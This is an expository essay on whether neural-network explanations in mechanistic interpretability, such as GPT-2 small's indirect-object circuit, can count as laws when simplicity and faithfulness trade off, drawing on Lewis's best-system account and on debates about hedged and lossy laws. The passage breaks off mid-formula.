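# What counts as a genuine explanation of a neural network when simplicity and faithfulness conflict

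## What are circuits, faithfulness and compactness?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and computations. A short explanation is easy to grasp but gets some cases wrong, while a long one may get nearly every case right but teach little. A similar conflict appears in philosophy of science, in the best-system account of laws of nature, which holds that the laws are the statements that best balance simplicity against information about the world. The comparison is useful only if it is clear what researchers claim when they explain a network and how they check it.

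### Weights, activations and attention heads

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic, arranged in layers that each work on the results of the layers before them. Numbers called weights govern the arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, and afterwards they stay fixed. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every input.

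Most current language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial numbers and the contributions of every component so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Because the contributions add up, a researcher can remove or swap one of them and leave the rest in place. The network uses the stream at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has served as a standard test subject, has about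 124 million weights and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP.

Anyone who downloads GPT-2 small has all of its weights and can compute any activation exactly, but that doesn't yet explain the network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but the network learns its abilities, so there is no blueprint to consult. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) noted how odd this situation is. People understand the code that builds and trains a network, and it fits on a few screens. But although Lillicrap and Kording had a complete description of the trained network, nobody they knew felt able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

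Lillicrap and Kording thought compactness was missing. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short strategy for Go. Lillicrap and Kording expected networks with broad abilities to be as hard to summarize as Go, or harder, because much of what these networks learn consists of particular facts about the world that do not compress. If they are right, every short account of a capable network will leave something out.

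### How researchers find and test a circuit

Researchers usually explain a network's behaviour by identifying a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they say produces the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts any sparse subgraph as a circuit if it recovers a substantial fraction of the network's performance on a task. It adds that the circuit researchers find depends on the method they use to search for it.

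The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A competent reader completes this with "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, describes a three-step workflow that most studies of this kind share. First, the researcher chooses a behaviour, collects prompts that bring it out and fixes a measure of how strongly the network shows it. Second, the researcher decides what to count as a part. Attention heads and MLPs are a convenient choice, though perhaps not the natural one. With these as the parts, GPT-2 small becomes a graph with roughly 32,000 edges, since each component's output reaches every later component. Third, the researcher prunes the graph,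 switching off pieces and checking that the behaviour survives, until only a small subgraph remains.

The crudest way to switch off a component, which is called ablation, is to set its signal to zero. But later components may depend on the usual level of that signal, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead replaced the activation of each component outside the circuit with its mean over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This keeps the information that is constant across those sentences, that a name occurs at a given place, and removes the information that varies, which name it is.

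A third way is to take the substitute from another input. The researcher runs the network on the original prompt and on a corrupted prompt in which, say, a name has changed. The researcher then reruns the original prompt, replacing the signals from everything outside the circuit with those from the corrupted run. If the output still favours "Mary", the components inside the circuit must have supplied the information. The choice among zeros, averages and corrupted inputs can change which circuit the search returns.

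### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation, or a circuit run alone, reproduces what the full network does. One common measure compares probabilities for the next token. Let M be the network's distribution over possible next tokens, C the distribution when only the circuit is left intact, and E the distribution when every part is ablated. Then

faithfulness = 1 − D(M ‖ C) / D(M ‖ E)

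where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: for each token, take the network's probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the network's probability and the other one, and add up the results. The divergence is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. A perfect match therefore scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0.

Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, the circuit alone gives 0.8 and 0.2, and full ablation gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is about 0.037 for the circuit and 0.368 for full ablation, so the faithfulness is 0.90. Khadka uses this score for GPT-2 small, and *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to two newer language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, with 0.8 as the threshold for accepting a circuit.

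Wang and colleagues measured a simpler quantity, the logit difference. A logit is the raw score from which the network computes a token's probability, and the logit difference is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, it averaged 3.56 for the whole network, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. Their circuit, run alone, averaged 3.10, a shortfall of 0.46. The circuit's average is 87% of the network's and corresponds to odds of about 22 to 1.

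A high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit contains everything the network uses. If a network has two identical circuits running in parallel, and either is enough to produce the right answer, then one alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only that one leaves out the other. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness, meaning that the circuit and the network should still behave alike after a researcher deletes the same components from both. The one-circuit explanation fails this test because deleting that circuit leaves nothing in the explanation, while the network still gives the right answer.

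Conversely, minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary components. For each component, there must be some set of other components in the circuit such that removing the component along with that set gives a clearly different result from removing the set alone.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. They found it by working backwards from the output, asking at each stage which earlier heads directly affected the ones already identified. By their account, the circuit carries out a three-step algorithm: identify the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), remove every name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

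Three of the classes are mainly responsible for the answer. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence and reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John". The name-mover heads copy whichever name they attend to most, which is now "Mary". Two smaller classes help to detect the repetition. Another class, the negative name movers, makes the right answer less likely, which may guard against confident mistakes.

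The researchers did not expect the seventh class of heads, which they called backup name movers. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name to the output started copying it. They included eight of these backup heads in the circuit.

The circuit did well enough on minimality, since every head accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference in some setting. It did less well on completeness. Deleting heads at random, or a whole class at a time, revealed no large gap between the circuit and the network, but a search for deletions that would maximise the gap found one of 3.09, nearly the size of the entire effect. Most of the sets of heads that produced such gaps followed no recognisable pattern. The circuit therefore reproduced most of the behaviour under ordinary conditions, but it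 did not describe all the mechanisms in the network.

Compactness means how short an explanation is, which depends on whether one counts components, connections, bits or steps of proof. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, or 18% of the 144 in GPT-2 small. They give the figure as 1.1% because they count each head separately at each position in the sentence, and most heads matter at only one position. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which they left running, although the network cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. Khadka counts connections, or edges, in a circuit for a different behaviour of the same network, choosing "he" or "she" after a person's name. The search ended with 390 of about 32,000 edges and a faithfulness of 0.995.

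Results are usually not that good. In Khadka's experience, circuits become less faithful as they get smaller, so a fair comparison of two circuits has to hold either size or faithfulness fixed. In a late 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely sparse, sufficient for the behaviour and necessary for it all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. An explanation's residual is whatever it leaves out or gets wrong.

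### Two extremes

The conflict is clearest at the two extremes. One extreme is a copy of the weights. A "circuit" that includes every component leaves nothing to ablate, so its faithfulness is exactly 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss the equivalent for a single input, a full trace of the computation, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The trace is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. It can always be produced, but they remark that it is usually neither concise nor illuminating. Someone who wanted to know why GPT-2 small wrote "Mary" would learn only that the arithmetic produced that output.

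The rule "it names the other person" is at the other end. Anyone can remember it, and it does very well on the sentences of Wang and colleagues, where the network preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But they also built sentences in which both names occur twice, by inserting a remark about Mary's day before John gives her anything. The network preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of them.

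The rule also fails in unexpected places. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 such prompts with a stricter test, in which the first word the network produced had to be the right name. It passed on 79.7% of them. When the object that changed hands was "the keys", the network failed on 42 of 45 prompts (93.3%). With the seven other objects, such as a drink or a book, it failed on 7.5%. The failure rate for the keys stayed between 75.0% and 93.3% in five separate random draws of prompts, so the effect is not limited to one sample. The cause remains unclear, and the researchers' first guess about it failed their own checks.

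The rule could be amended to say that the network names the other person, except when the object is the keys. On Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's counts, the amended rule describes 278 of the 300 prompts correctly, or 92.7%, compared with 79.7% for the plain rule. Thirteen percentage points seems a large gain for one short clause. The remaining 22 errors would take more clauses to fix, since no single exception of that kind covers them, and a rule with a clause for every failure would be a list of what the network does. As clauses are added, the rule at some point stops being too crude, and at a later point stops being an explanation. Neither faithfulness nor compactness alone determines where those points are.

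### Three kinds of lossy regularity

A lossy regularity is a rule about a network that is shorter than the facts it summarises but wrong about some of them. The work on indirect objects contains three such rules, which are easy to confuse.

"It names the other person" is a rule about the network's outputs. We can test it using only prompts and the network's answers, and it is wrong on any prompt where the network gives a different answer. The rule doesn't describe how the network produces its answers, and many different algorithms can produce the same ones. For this reason, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "mechanistic" for accounts that show how a regularity arises from parts and their organised activities.

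The 26 heads are a subgraph of the network. The claim is that they suffice for the behaviour, and researchers test it by ablation, replacing the other heads' outputs with averages or corrupted signals. Such a claim can be partly wrong, as the missing 13% of the logit difference shows, and it can also fail on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports ordinary prompts of the same type on which the circuit's output differs widely from the network's.

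The claim is that the network implements an algorithm that lists the names, removes the repeated ones and gives the one left over. Implementing it requires more than matching its outputs, because an algorithm can predict every answer even if its intermediate steps differ from the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer.

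Each of the three raises a separate question, which later sections discuss. The first is whether a rule about outputs can have exceptions and still be something like a law. The second is whether a good score is a reason to believe in a particular subgraph. The third is when an algorithm that fits only approximately should be called the network's mechanism.

The difference between these claims matters in practice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested sentences in which Mary and John each occur twice. On these sentences the algorithm removes both names, so it has no name to output. The whole network still scored "Mary" above "John" in about 89% of cases, with a logit difference of 2.118. The circuit alone had a larger logit difference than the network it was supposed to explain, at 2.722. When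 Mary occurred three times, the difference was 3.174 for the circuit and only 1.227 for the network.

The circuit suppressed "John" every time because the test's ablation had cut every route into the duplicate-detecting heads except the one from the second "John", leaving it as the only repetition they could detect. In the intact network, the routes from the other words are open, and one of the S-inhibition heads splits its attention between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John". On the same sentences, the rule about outputs is mostly right, the algorithm gives no answer, and the subgraph gives the right answer for a reason that does not hold in the network.

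## How does the best-system account decide what is a law?

Some true generalisations are not laws of nature. Presumably no sphere of gold or enriched uranium is a mile across. The uranium generalisation follows from laws, because that much uranium would explode before anyone could assemble it, but the gold one just happens to be true. Philosophers disagree about where this difference comes from. Some think that laws govern events, so that something beyond the events makes them conform. Others think that laws are only special patterns in what happens. Hall, in *Humean Reductionism About Laws Of Nature*, considers this the central question about laws. The best-system account takes the second view, and Bielińska (2026), in *Is the Best System Account of laws of nature really compatible with scientific practice?*, calls it the most popular account on which laws exist but do not govern.

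In 1843 John Stuart Mill asked for the fewest and simplest assumptions from which the whole order of nature would follow. Frank Ramsey proposed a similar theory in 1928 but later abandoned it. David Lewis revived it in 1973 and revised it in 1983 and 1994. Lewis supposed that the world fundamentally consists of a mosaic of local facts, such as the charge of a particle at one place or the value of a field at another. On his account, laws belong to the most efficient description of the mosaic and are not extra pieces of it.

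### Simplicity, strength and fit

*Accept No Substitutes* (Sider 2025) presents the account as a competition between systems, whose outcome doesn't depend on anyone making the comparison. A system is a set of true sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them. Systems vary in simplicity and strength. A system is simple if the rest of it can be derived from a few short axioms. It is strong if it gives a lot of information about the world, and Lewis measured this by how many possibilities the system rules out. "All planets move in ellipses" is stronger than "all planets move in closed curves" because it also rules out closed curves that aren't ellipses.

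The best system is the one that best balances simplicity and strength, and the laws are the general statements in it, whether axioms or theorems. The system can also include particular facts if they add enough strength for their length. Lewis thought some facts about the Big Bang might qualify for inclusion, but he did not count them as laws.

This explains the difference between gold and uranium. The uranium statement follows from axioms about atomic nuclei that any good system needs anyway. The gold statement would need its own axiom, which would add very little to the system. So whether a generalisation is a law depends on what else is true and how well it fits with the rest.

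Simplicity and strength are each easy to achieve alone. A system whose only axiom is "everything is self-identical" is very simple but contains no information about the world, while a system that lists the value of every field at every point is complete but doesn't summarise anything. Lewis also had to restrict the language of the axioms to natural properties, those that mark real divisions in the world, because otherwise one could make any system short by inventing a word for its content.

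If the laws involve chance, the account needs a further virtue. A system that gives only chances does not imply what will happen, so its strength is hard to compare with that of a system that does. Jaag and Loew explain in *Making best systems best for us* that Lewis added fit in 1994, which is how probable a system makes the actual course of events. Suppose a very small world's whole history is 100 coin tosses, 60 of which land heads. A system that gives heads a chance of 0.6 makes that exact sequence about 7.5 times as probable as a system that gives heads a chance of 0.5. A list of all the results makes the sequence certain, but it has 100 entries. Whether the better fit of 0.6 justifies giving up the simpler "equal chances" depends on how much simplicity one would trade for a given gain in fit.

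### If nature is kind

Lewis outlined what strength is but gave no exact way to measure it. He also left open how to measure simplicity and how to weigh the two against each other. Sider points out that the theory is only a schema until someone fixes all three measures. Using the standards of working physicists, the obvious choice, would make the existence of laws depend on physicists. If a law is by definition whatever wins by the standards of physics departments in 2025, then there would have been no laws if there had been no physics departments. One could avoid this by naming the present standard and defining laws by it, whether or not anyone uses it. Lewis thought that this only made the problem harder to state. Sider thinks the remaining problem is a lack of objectivity. Another community could use a different standard and call different statements laws, and neither community would be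 mistaken, just as two subcultures can each use "cool song" for the music that suits their own taste.

Lewis replied that if nature is kind, one system will be so much better than the others that it ranks first by any reasonable standard. Sider agrees that laws would then be objective, since every reasonable standard would pick out the same laws. "Reasonable" excludes contrived standards, such as one that ranks a full listing of the facts first but is otherwise normal. But whether nature is kind depends on the facts, and the account does not guarantee it.

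GPT-2 small's trouble with "the keys" gives an idea of what a kind case looks like. On Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 300 prompts, the rule "it names the other person" is right 239 times, or 278 times with an exception for the keys. Suppose that each of the 22 remaining errors needs its own clause, so that a rule with 23 clauses is right all 300 times. If a clause costs as much as c correct predictions are worth, the three rules score

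239, 278 − c and 300 − 23c.

The rule with one exception wins whenever c is between 1 and 39, so two people could value brevity very differently and still choose the same rule. In an unkind case, the first clause might fix 20 errors, the next 15, the next 10, and so on, so that even a modest change in c could change which rule wins.

Counting clauses is only one possible measure of simplicity, and two of the three rules in the example are wrong about some prompts. Lewis considered only true systems, so whether a rule with exceptions can be a law is a separate question.

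### Does the account match scientific practice?

The account is appealing partly because it seems to describe what scientists do. Physicists look for a few principles that cover a great deal, without mentioning hidden powers or dispositions. Maxwell originally wrote his theory of electromagnetism as more than a dozen equations, which physicists now write as four.

Bielińska argues that the match disappears when one looks at laws as physicists write them, mostly as equations. One example is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It describes a gas of point-like particles that exert no forces on each other between collisions. No such gas exists, so the equation describes nothing in the mosaic and cannot belong to the best system. The philosopher Toby Friend has replied that each idealised law has a more accurate counterpart. The van der Waals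 equation, for instance, adds terms for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, and it becomes the ideal gas law when those terms are zero. Bielińska answers that scientists treat both equations as laws, and that physicists know of no such counterpart for some idealised laws, including Planck's law for the radiation of a perfectly black body.

Approximations fail for a different reason. Newton's theory of gravity, taken as an approximation to Einstein's, is meant to describe real systems, but no real system obeys it exactly. If the account allowed small errors, it would need a limit on their size. For example, a force of 1 newton should accelerate a mass of 1 kilogram at 1 metre per second squared. Bielińska asks whether 1.2 would be close enough, and whether 1.02 would.

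She raises eight problems, some stronger than others. Several concern notation. Gauss's law of electricity is shorter with the divergence symbol than with the derivatives written out, but a system that uses the symbol also has to define it. A defender could compare systems in their shortest forms, counting the definitions, though this still requires an agreed list of basic symbols. She also objects that no body satisfies Newton's second law exactly, because friction and other disturbances are always present. This objection seems mistaken, since the force in that law is the total force, which includes friction.

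Idealisations and approximations are a more serious difficulty, but only if the account has to count everything physicists call a law as a law. Hall discusses only the fundamental laws of physics and regards the "laws" of other sciences as a kind of causal generalisation. Someone who agrees can say that the ideal gas law is a useful falsehood and leave it out of the best system. This response is much less attractive when applying the account to neural networks, where almost every explanation is an idealisation or an approximation.

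### From laws to circuits

Nobody seems to have worked out the whole application in print, but it is possible to reconstruct how it would go.

For a neural network, the counterpart of the mosaic is what the network does on some set of inputs, which can mean only its outputs or its activations as well. The competing systems are the candidate explanations: a rule about outputs, a circuit, an algorithm, or the full set of weights. A circuit must be put as a statement before it can compete. For Wang and colleagues' circuit, the statement would be that the network's output on these sentences is what the 26 heads produce when every other head is held at its average.

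Simplicity corresponds to compactness. Sider's point about measures applies here, because the same circuit makes up either 18% or 1.1% of the network's heads, depending on how one counts them.

A system can also be made to look simple by packing its detail into one number. Jaag and Loew discuss Hall's example of a "phony fundamental constant", a single number made by interleaving the digits of every particle's position, mass and charge at one instant. Together with deterministic laws, that number implies the whole history of the universe, yet it can be written as one symbol. One could likewise combine all 124 million weights of GPT-2 small into one number, w, and explain the network by saying that it runs the standard computation with w. The natural objection is that w has far too many digits to be simple. Hall answers this objection in physics by saying that the genuine constants of nature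 are just as complex when written out. That answer doesn't work for w, because the weights have finite precision. At 32 bits each, they take up about 500 megabytes, and a sensible measure of simplicity can count all of it.

An explanation's strength depends on how many inputs it covers and how much information it gives about the model's output for each. For example, "the model will write a name" is weaker than "the model will write Mary", which is weaker than a full set of probabilities for the next token.

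Fit corresponds closely to faithfulness. A program usually picks the next token by drawing at random from the language model's probabilities. Suppose someone records a long series of tokens drawn from the network's probabilities M. On average, each token makes the record less probable under a circuit's probabilities C than under M by a factor of e^D(M ‖ C), where D(M ‖ C) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the faithfulness score. If a circuit gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and the network gives 0.9, the divergence is about 0.037. After 100 such tokens, a typical record is about 40 times less probable under the circuit than under the network. If everything is ablated and both names have a probability of 0.5, the record is about 10^16 times less probable than under the network. The faithfulness score is therefore a rescaled measure of fit, with the network itself at 1 and full ablation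 at 0.

Lewis weighs three virtues, but researchers who study circuits usually report only two numbers, faithfulness and size. They leave out strength, or at least the part of it that depends on how many inputs an explanation covers. Researchers fix that coverage in advance when they choose the prompts, so a circuit can score 0.99 on faithfulness and still leave most of what the network does unexplained.

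A threshold like the 0.8 in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* is one crude way to set the balance between simplicity and faithfulness. A circuit that scores 0.79 is rejected however small it is, and if the smallest circuit above the threshold is chosen, one that scores 0.95 gets no credit for the higher score.

### One task, one network or many networks

Which explanation is best depends heavily on which facts it has to cover. Most circuit studies cover a single task. If the facts are the network's answers to 300 prompts about Mary and John, even a list of those answers is far shorter than the weights, and a one-line rule is shorter still. But the researcher chose the prompts, and the circuit for identifying indirect objects stopped matching the network when the sentences repeated the names more often.

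Hall makes a similar comparison between Kepler and Newton. Kepler's laws describe how the planets move. Newton's are more accurate, and they also cover how the planets would have moved if conditions had been different. A circuit for one task is limited in the same way as Kepler's laws. The best-system account has difficulty explaining why anyone should prefer Newton's laws for their wider coverage. If laws only summarise what actually happens, covering what might have happened seems unnecessary. Jaag and Loew respond by amending the account so that the best system is the one that organises information most usefully for creatures with limited minds. For a network, wide coverage has a more practical use, because someone may later enter one of the untested sentences.

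This suggests considering all possible inputs to one network. GPT-2 small reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it has about 10^4814 possible inputs of full length, nearly all of them gibberish. If every input counts equally, an explanation of how the network handles English adds almost no strength, so we have to decide how much each input counts before comparing explanations.

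The weights are far longer than a list of 300 answers but far shorter than a list of 10^4814, and they get every answer right. On this choice of facts, they might well be the best system. But then every true generalisation about the network's behaviour follows from the best system and counts as a law, including its failure rate on sentences about keys. Jaag and Loew describe the same problem in physics. If electric charge is conserved and the universe's total charge is Q at one moment, then the total is always Q. The best system might well contain both the conservation law and the particular fact about how much charge there is, so the account would make it a law that the total is Q, although physicists do not treat it as one.

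The remaining option is to take the facts from many networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is already emerging, which they call learning mechanics. They focus on large-scale statistics of training and performance and do not want a theory that covers everything, since a map at full resolution would be as big as the world and of little use.

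One of their examples is neural scaling laws. Within a family of similar networks, the error on new data falls as a power of the computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. If the error is proportional to computation to the power −α, every tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by 10^−α. Another example is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Simon and colleagues report that the sharpest curvature of the error, as a function of the weights, typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, 2/η is 200. This value arises because each step near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots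 by more than the last.

These regularities look much more like the laws Lewis had in mind. They are short, cover many cases, and apply to networks that nobody has trained yet. The weights of any one network become particular facts, and a quirk about keys doesn't count as a law unless other networks share it. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most large-scale statistics obey no simple law, or don't appear to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Greater generality also means losing detail, because a scaling law predicts a network's average error but doesn't explain why GPT-2 small wrote "Mary".

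### Where the analogy fails

Physicists are still looking for the fundamental laws, and the best-system account is a theory of what they are looking for. In a neural network, the basic law is already known. It is the forward pass, the sequence of additions and multiplications that turns an input into an output, which is written in the code and which anyone with the weights can carry out. Simon and colleagues make the same point about training, that the equations of motion are known and the obstacle is complexity. The dispute about whether laws govern or merely summarise also matters little here, since a computer produces each output by executing the forward pass. So the account can at most help us choose among shorter descriptions of the network.

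Another difference is that researchers can rerun a network with a part removed, whereas the history of the universe happens only once. For Lewis, claims about what would have happened if one particle had been missing depend on the laws, so one has to settle the laws first. With a network, a researcher can remove an attention head, run the same sentence again and add the result to the facts that an explanation has to cover. Two explanations may predict the same ordinary outputs but different results when a head is removed. A comparison based only on ordinary outputs would treat them as equally strong, and the shorter would win even if it described the wrong parts.

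The explanation researchers want from a circuit also resembles a law of biology more than a law of fundamental physics. Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and their own project as its physics. Biologists describe organs and cells that have a history and vary between organisms, and their generalisations usually have exceptions. They still say that mammals bear live young, even though the platypus and the echidnas lay eggs. Lewis's rules would exclude that statement from every system because it is false as it stands.

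## Can a rule with exceptions still be a law?

A rule that is right in 95% of cases is false as a general statement, so on Lewis's original view it is no more a law than "mammals bear live young", however short or useful it is. The same standard would exclude almost everything researchers have published about circuits. Several philosophers have tried to define laws in a way that allows exceptions. They were writing about physics, biology and medicine, so applying their proposals to circuits is an inference.

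### Lossy laws

David Braddon-Mitchell made the most direct proposal in "Lossy Laws" (2001). He relied on a distinction from computing, which Wheeler explains in *Humeanism and Exceptions in the Fundamental Laws of Physics* (2017). Lossless compression shrinks a file so that a program can restore the original exactly. It suits text, where a few wrong letters can ruin the meaning. Lossy compression permanently discards some information to make the file much smaller. JPEG uses it for photographs, since people barely notice the missing detail.

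Braddon-Mitchell suggested that a system of laws could likewise be false in places if the errors bring a large enough gain in simplicity or strength. Accuracy then becomes one more virtue to weigh rather than a requirement. It was weighed this way in the earlier comparison of rules about GPT-2 small and "the keys". The rule with one exception could win despite being wrong on 22 of the 300 prompts, whereas Lewis would have accepted only the rule with 23 clauses.

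Bielińska's demand for a limit on the size of errors applies here too. One reply is that physicists manage without such a limit, since they fit straight lines through scattered measurements and have no single standard for error. She answers that a person has to decide to look for a straight line, which a deductive system cannot do. This is unconvincing because the account compares all possible systems, including the one with the straight line, whether or not anyone thinks of it. But the missing limit is a real gap. Lewis left open how much strength to give up for simplicity, and Braddon-Mitchell's proposal adds the question of how much error to accept for it.

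### Writing the exception into the law

Markus Schrenk keeps Lewis's requirement of truth and changes the law instead. Schrenk (2014), in *Better Best Systems and the Issue of CP-Laws*, starts from a remark by Lewis that a law with one small violation might survive if a clause permitted the exception. Suppose that all Fs are Gs, except in one tiny region of space and time. The law then becomes

∀u (Fu ∧ ¬@(x, y, z, t)u ⊃ Gu)

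In words, every F outside the region at (x, y, z, t) is G. Schrenk calls the region an index and the law an index law. He requires that some other region have exactly the same intrinsic properties but contain no exception. If the exceptional cases shared some feature H, we could instead state an ordinary law without exceptions, "all Fs that are not H are Gs".

Schrenk holds that sciences like biology have their own laws, and in these laws the exception clause lists individuals instead of places. For example, tigers have black and orange stripes, except for Siegfried and Roy, two albino tigers. No biologist could complete such a list, but Schrenk's theory is about what makes something a law, not how people find out. A biologist who adds "other things being equal" trusts that the law with its full list of exceptions belongs to the best system.

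Schrenk concedes that this has limits. The more laws have exceptions, and the larger the exceptional regions, the less likely it is that the system is the best one or that there is a best one at all. He doesn't regard this as a defect, because a messier world is less likely to have laws. He also points out that the winning system only has to be much better than its rivals, not good by any absolute standard.

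Wheeler objects that once the exception is part of the law, the law no longer has an exception, so Schrenk hasn't shown that laws can have them. Wheeler also argues that some laws of physics fail in every real case, so their lists of exceptions would have to include every case. Finally, if listing exceptions were enough, one could rescue any false generalisation that way, which would erase the difference between laws and accidents. This last objection seems too strong, since a rescued generalisation still has to belong to the best system to count as a law, and a long list of exceptions makes that unlikely. The objection about laws that always fail is harder to answer.

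An index in Schrenk's strict sense cannot occur among a neural network's outputs. With fixed weights, the same prompt always gives the same probabilities, so a failure must differ from every success in some feature of the prompt, such as "the keys". By Schrenk's standard, this feature calls for an ordinary law with a narrower scope, namely that GPT-2 small names the other person on sentences of this form without "the keys". By Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's counts, this law is still wrong on 19 of the 255 remaining prompts. If those 19 have nothing in common, they can be excluded only by listing them one at a time, like the tigers.

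### Lange's dilemma

Usually nobody knows all the exceptions to a law, so people hedge. Wheeler's example is the statement that taking aspirin daily reduces the risk of a heart attack. Someone who takes aspirin but eats twice as much as they should may increase their risk. One could add that the person must not overeat, must exercise and must have no genetic tendency to obesity, but the list has no obvious end, and the statement is false until the list is complete. One could instead say that aspirin reduces the risk "all else being equal", but if this only means "except when it doesn't", no evidence could count against the statement, so it is empty. Philosophers call this choice between a false law and an empty one Lange's dilemma, after a 1993 paper by Marc Lange. Hedged laws are also called ceteris paribus laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal".

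Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, conclude that nobody has an acceptable way to save hedged laws from triviality. They think the laws of fundamental physics need no hedges, and that philosophers should stop describing the achievements of other sciences as hedged laws. They also worry that scientists testing a hedged law could quietly change what counts as interference whenever new data don't fit.

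Lange himself is more optimistic. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (2002), he argues that a hedge can have a definite meaning without a complete list of exceptions, because examples can give people enough to reason about new cases. For example, chemists say that a compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass, unless it is something like ruby. In ruby, chromium atoms randomly replace some of the aluminium atoms, which are similar in size and bonding, so the proportions vary between samples. A chemist can then argue that the mineral olivine is also an exception, because iron and magnesium replace each other in the same way.

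Lange contrasts this with a runner, Jones, who says that he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. Asked what he means, Jones rules out muddy tracks, leg injuries and anything similar. He then fails on a dry track in good health and says that a race on the third Sunday in March counts as similar to a muddy track. His hedge now has no content. With a genuine hedge, people can justify calling something a disturbance without first checking whether the prediction failed.

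Kowalenko (2011) argues in *The epistemology of hedged laws* that the statistical model behind a claim determines what a hedge such as "other things being equal" means. One large study found that women who ate at least five ounces of nuts a week had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease. Here the hedge refers to the variables the researchers controlled for, such as age, weight, smoking and blood pressure. If another team controls for different variables, its hedge means something different, but neither hedge is vague.

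A claim about a circuit has a hedge of this kind. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads reproduce most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name on sentences built from certain templates, with the other heads held at their average. The templates and the ablation method define the hedge. By Lange's standard, the hedge would become empty if a researcher found prompts on which the circuit disagreed with the network and only then declared that these prompts were not instances of the task. So a researcher should be able to say whether a prompt belongs to the task before seeing the result.

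### The aspirin rule and the pendulum law

Wheeler thinks that the aspirin rule is a poor model for physics. Galileo's law of the pendulum gives the time T for one complete swing as

T = 2π√(l/g)

where l is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pendulum one metre long, T is about 2.006 seconds. The law assumes that the whole mass is at one point, that the pivot has no friction and that the swing is small. No real pendulum meets these conditions, so the law is never exactly right except by luck. Aspirin really does reduce the risk of a heart attack in many people, and in others it doesn't.

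In other ways the pendulum law is much better than the rule about aspirin. Physicists can state the conditions under which it would be exactly true and improve it piece by piece, as they improved Boyle's law into the ideal gas law and then the van der Waals equation. They can also predict when it will fail and by how much. If a pendulum swings 5 degrees to each side, its period is about 0.05% longer than the formula gives, and at 20 degrees it is about 0.8% longer. Nobody can do this for aspirin, because nobody knows all the circumstances that stop it from working. Wheeler reserves the name "ceteris paribus law" for rules like the aspirin one and calls laws like the pendulum's "ideal laws".

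"The network names the other person" resembles the aspirin rule. It is exactly right on most prompts but wrong on others, and the cause of the trouble with the keys is still unknown.

The claim that an attention head copies a name is closer to the pendulum law. A head gives every token it can read a score s and turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The weight of token i is

e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

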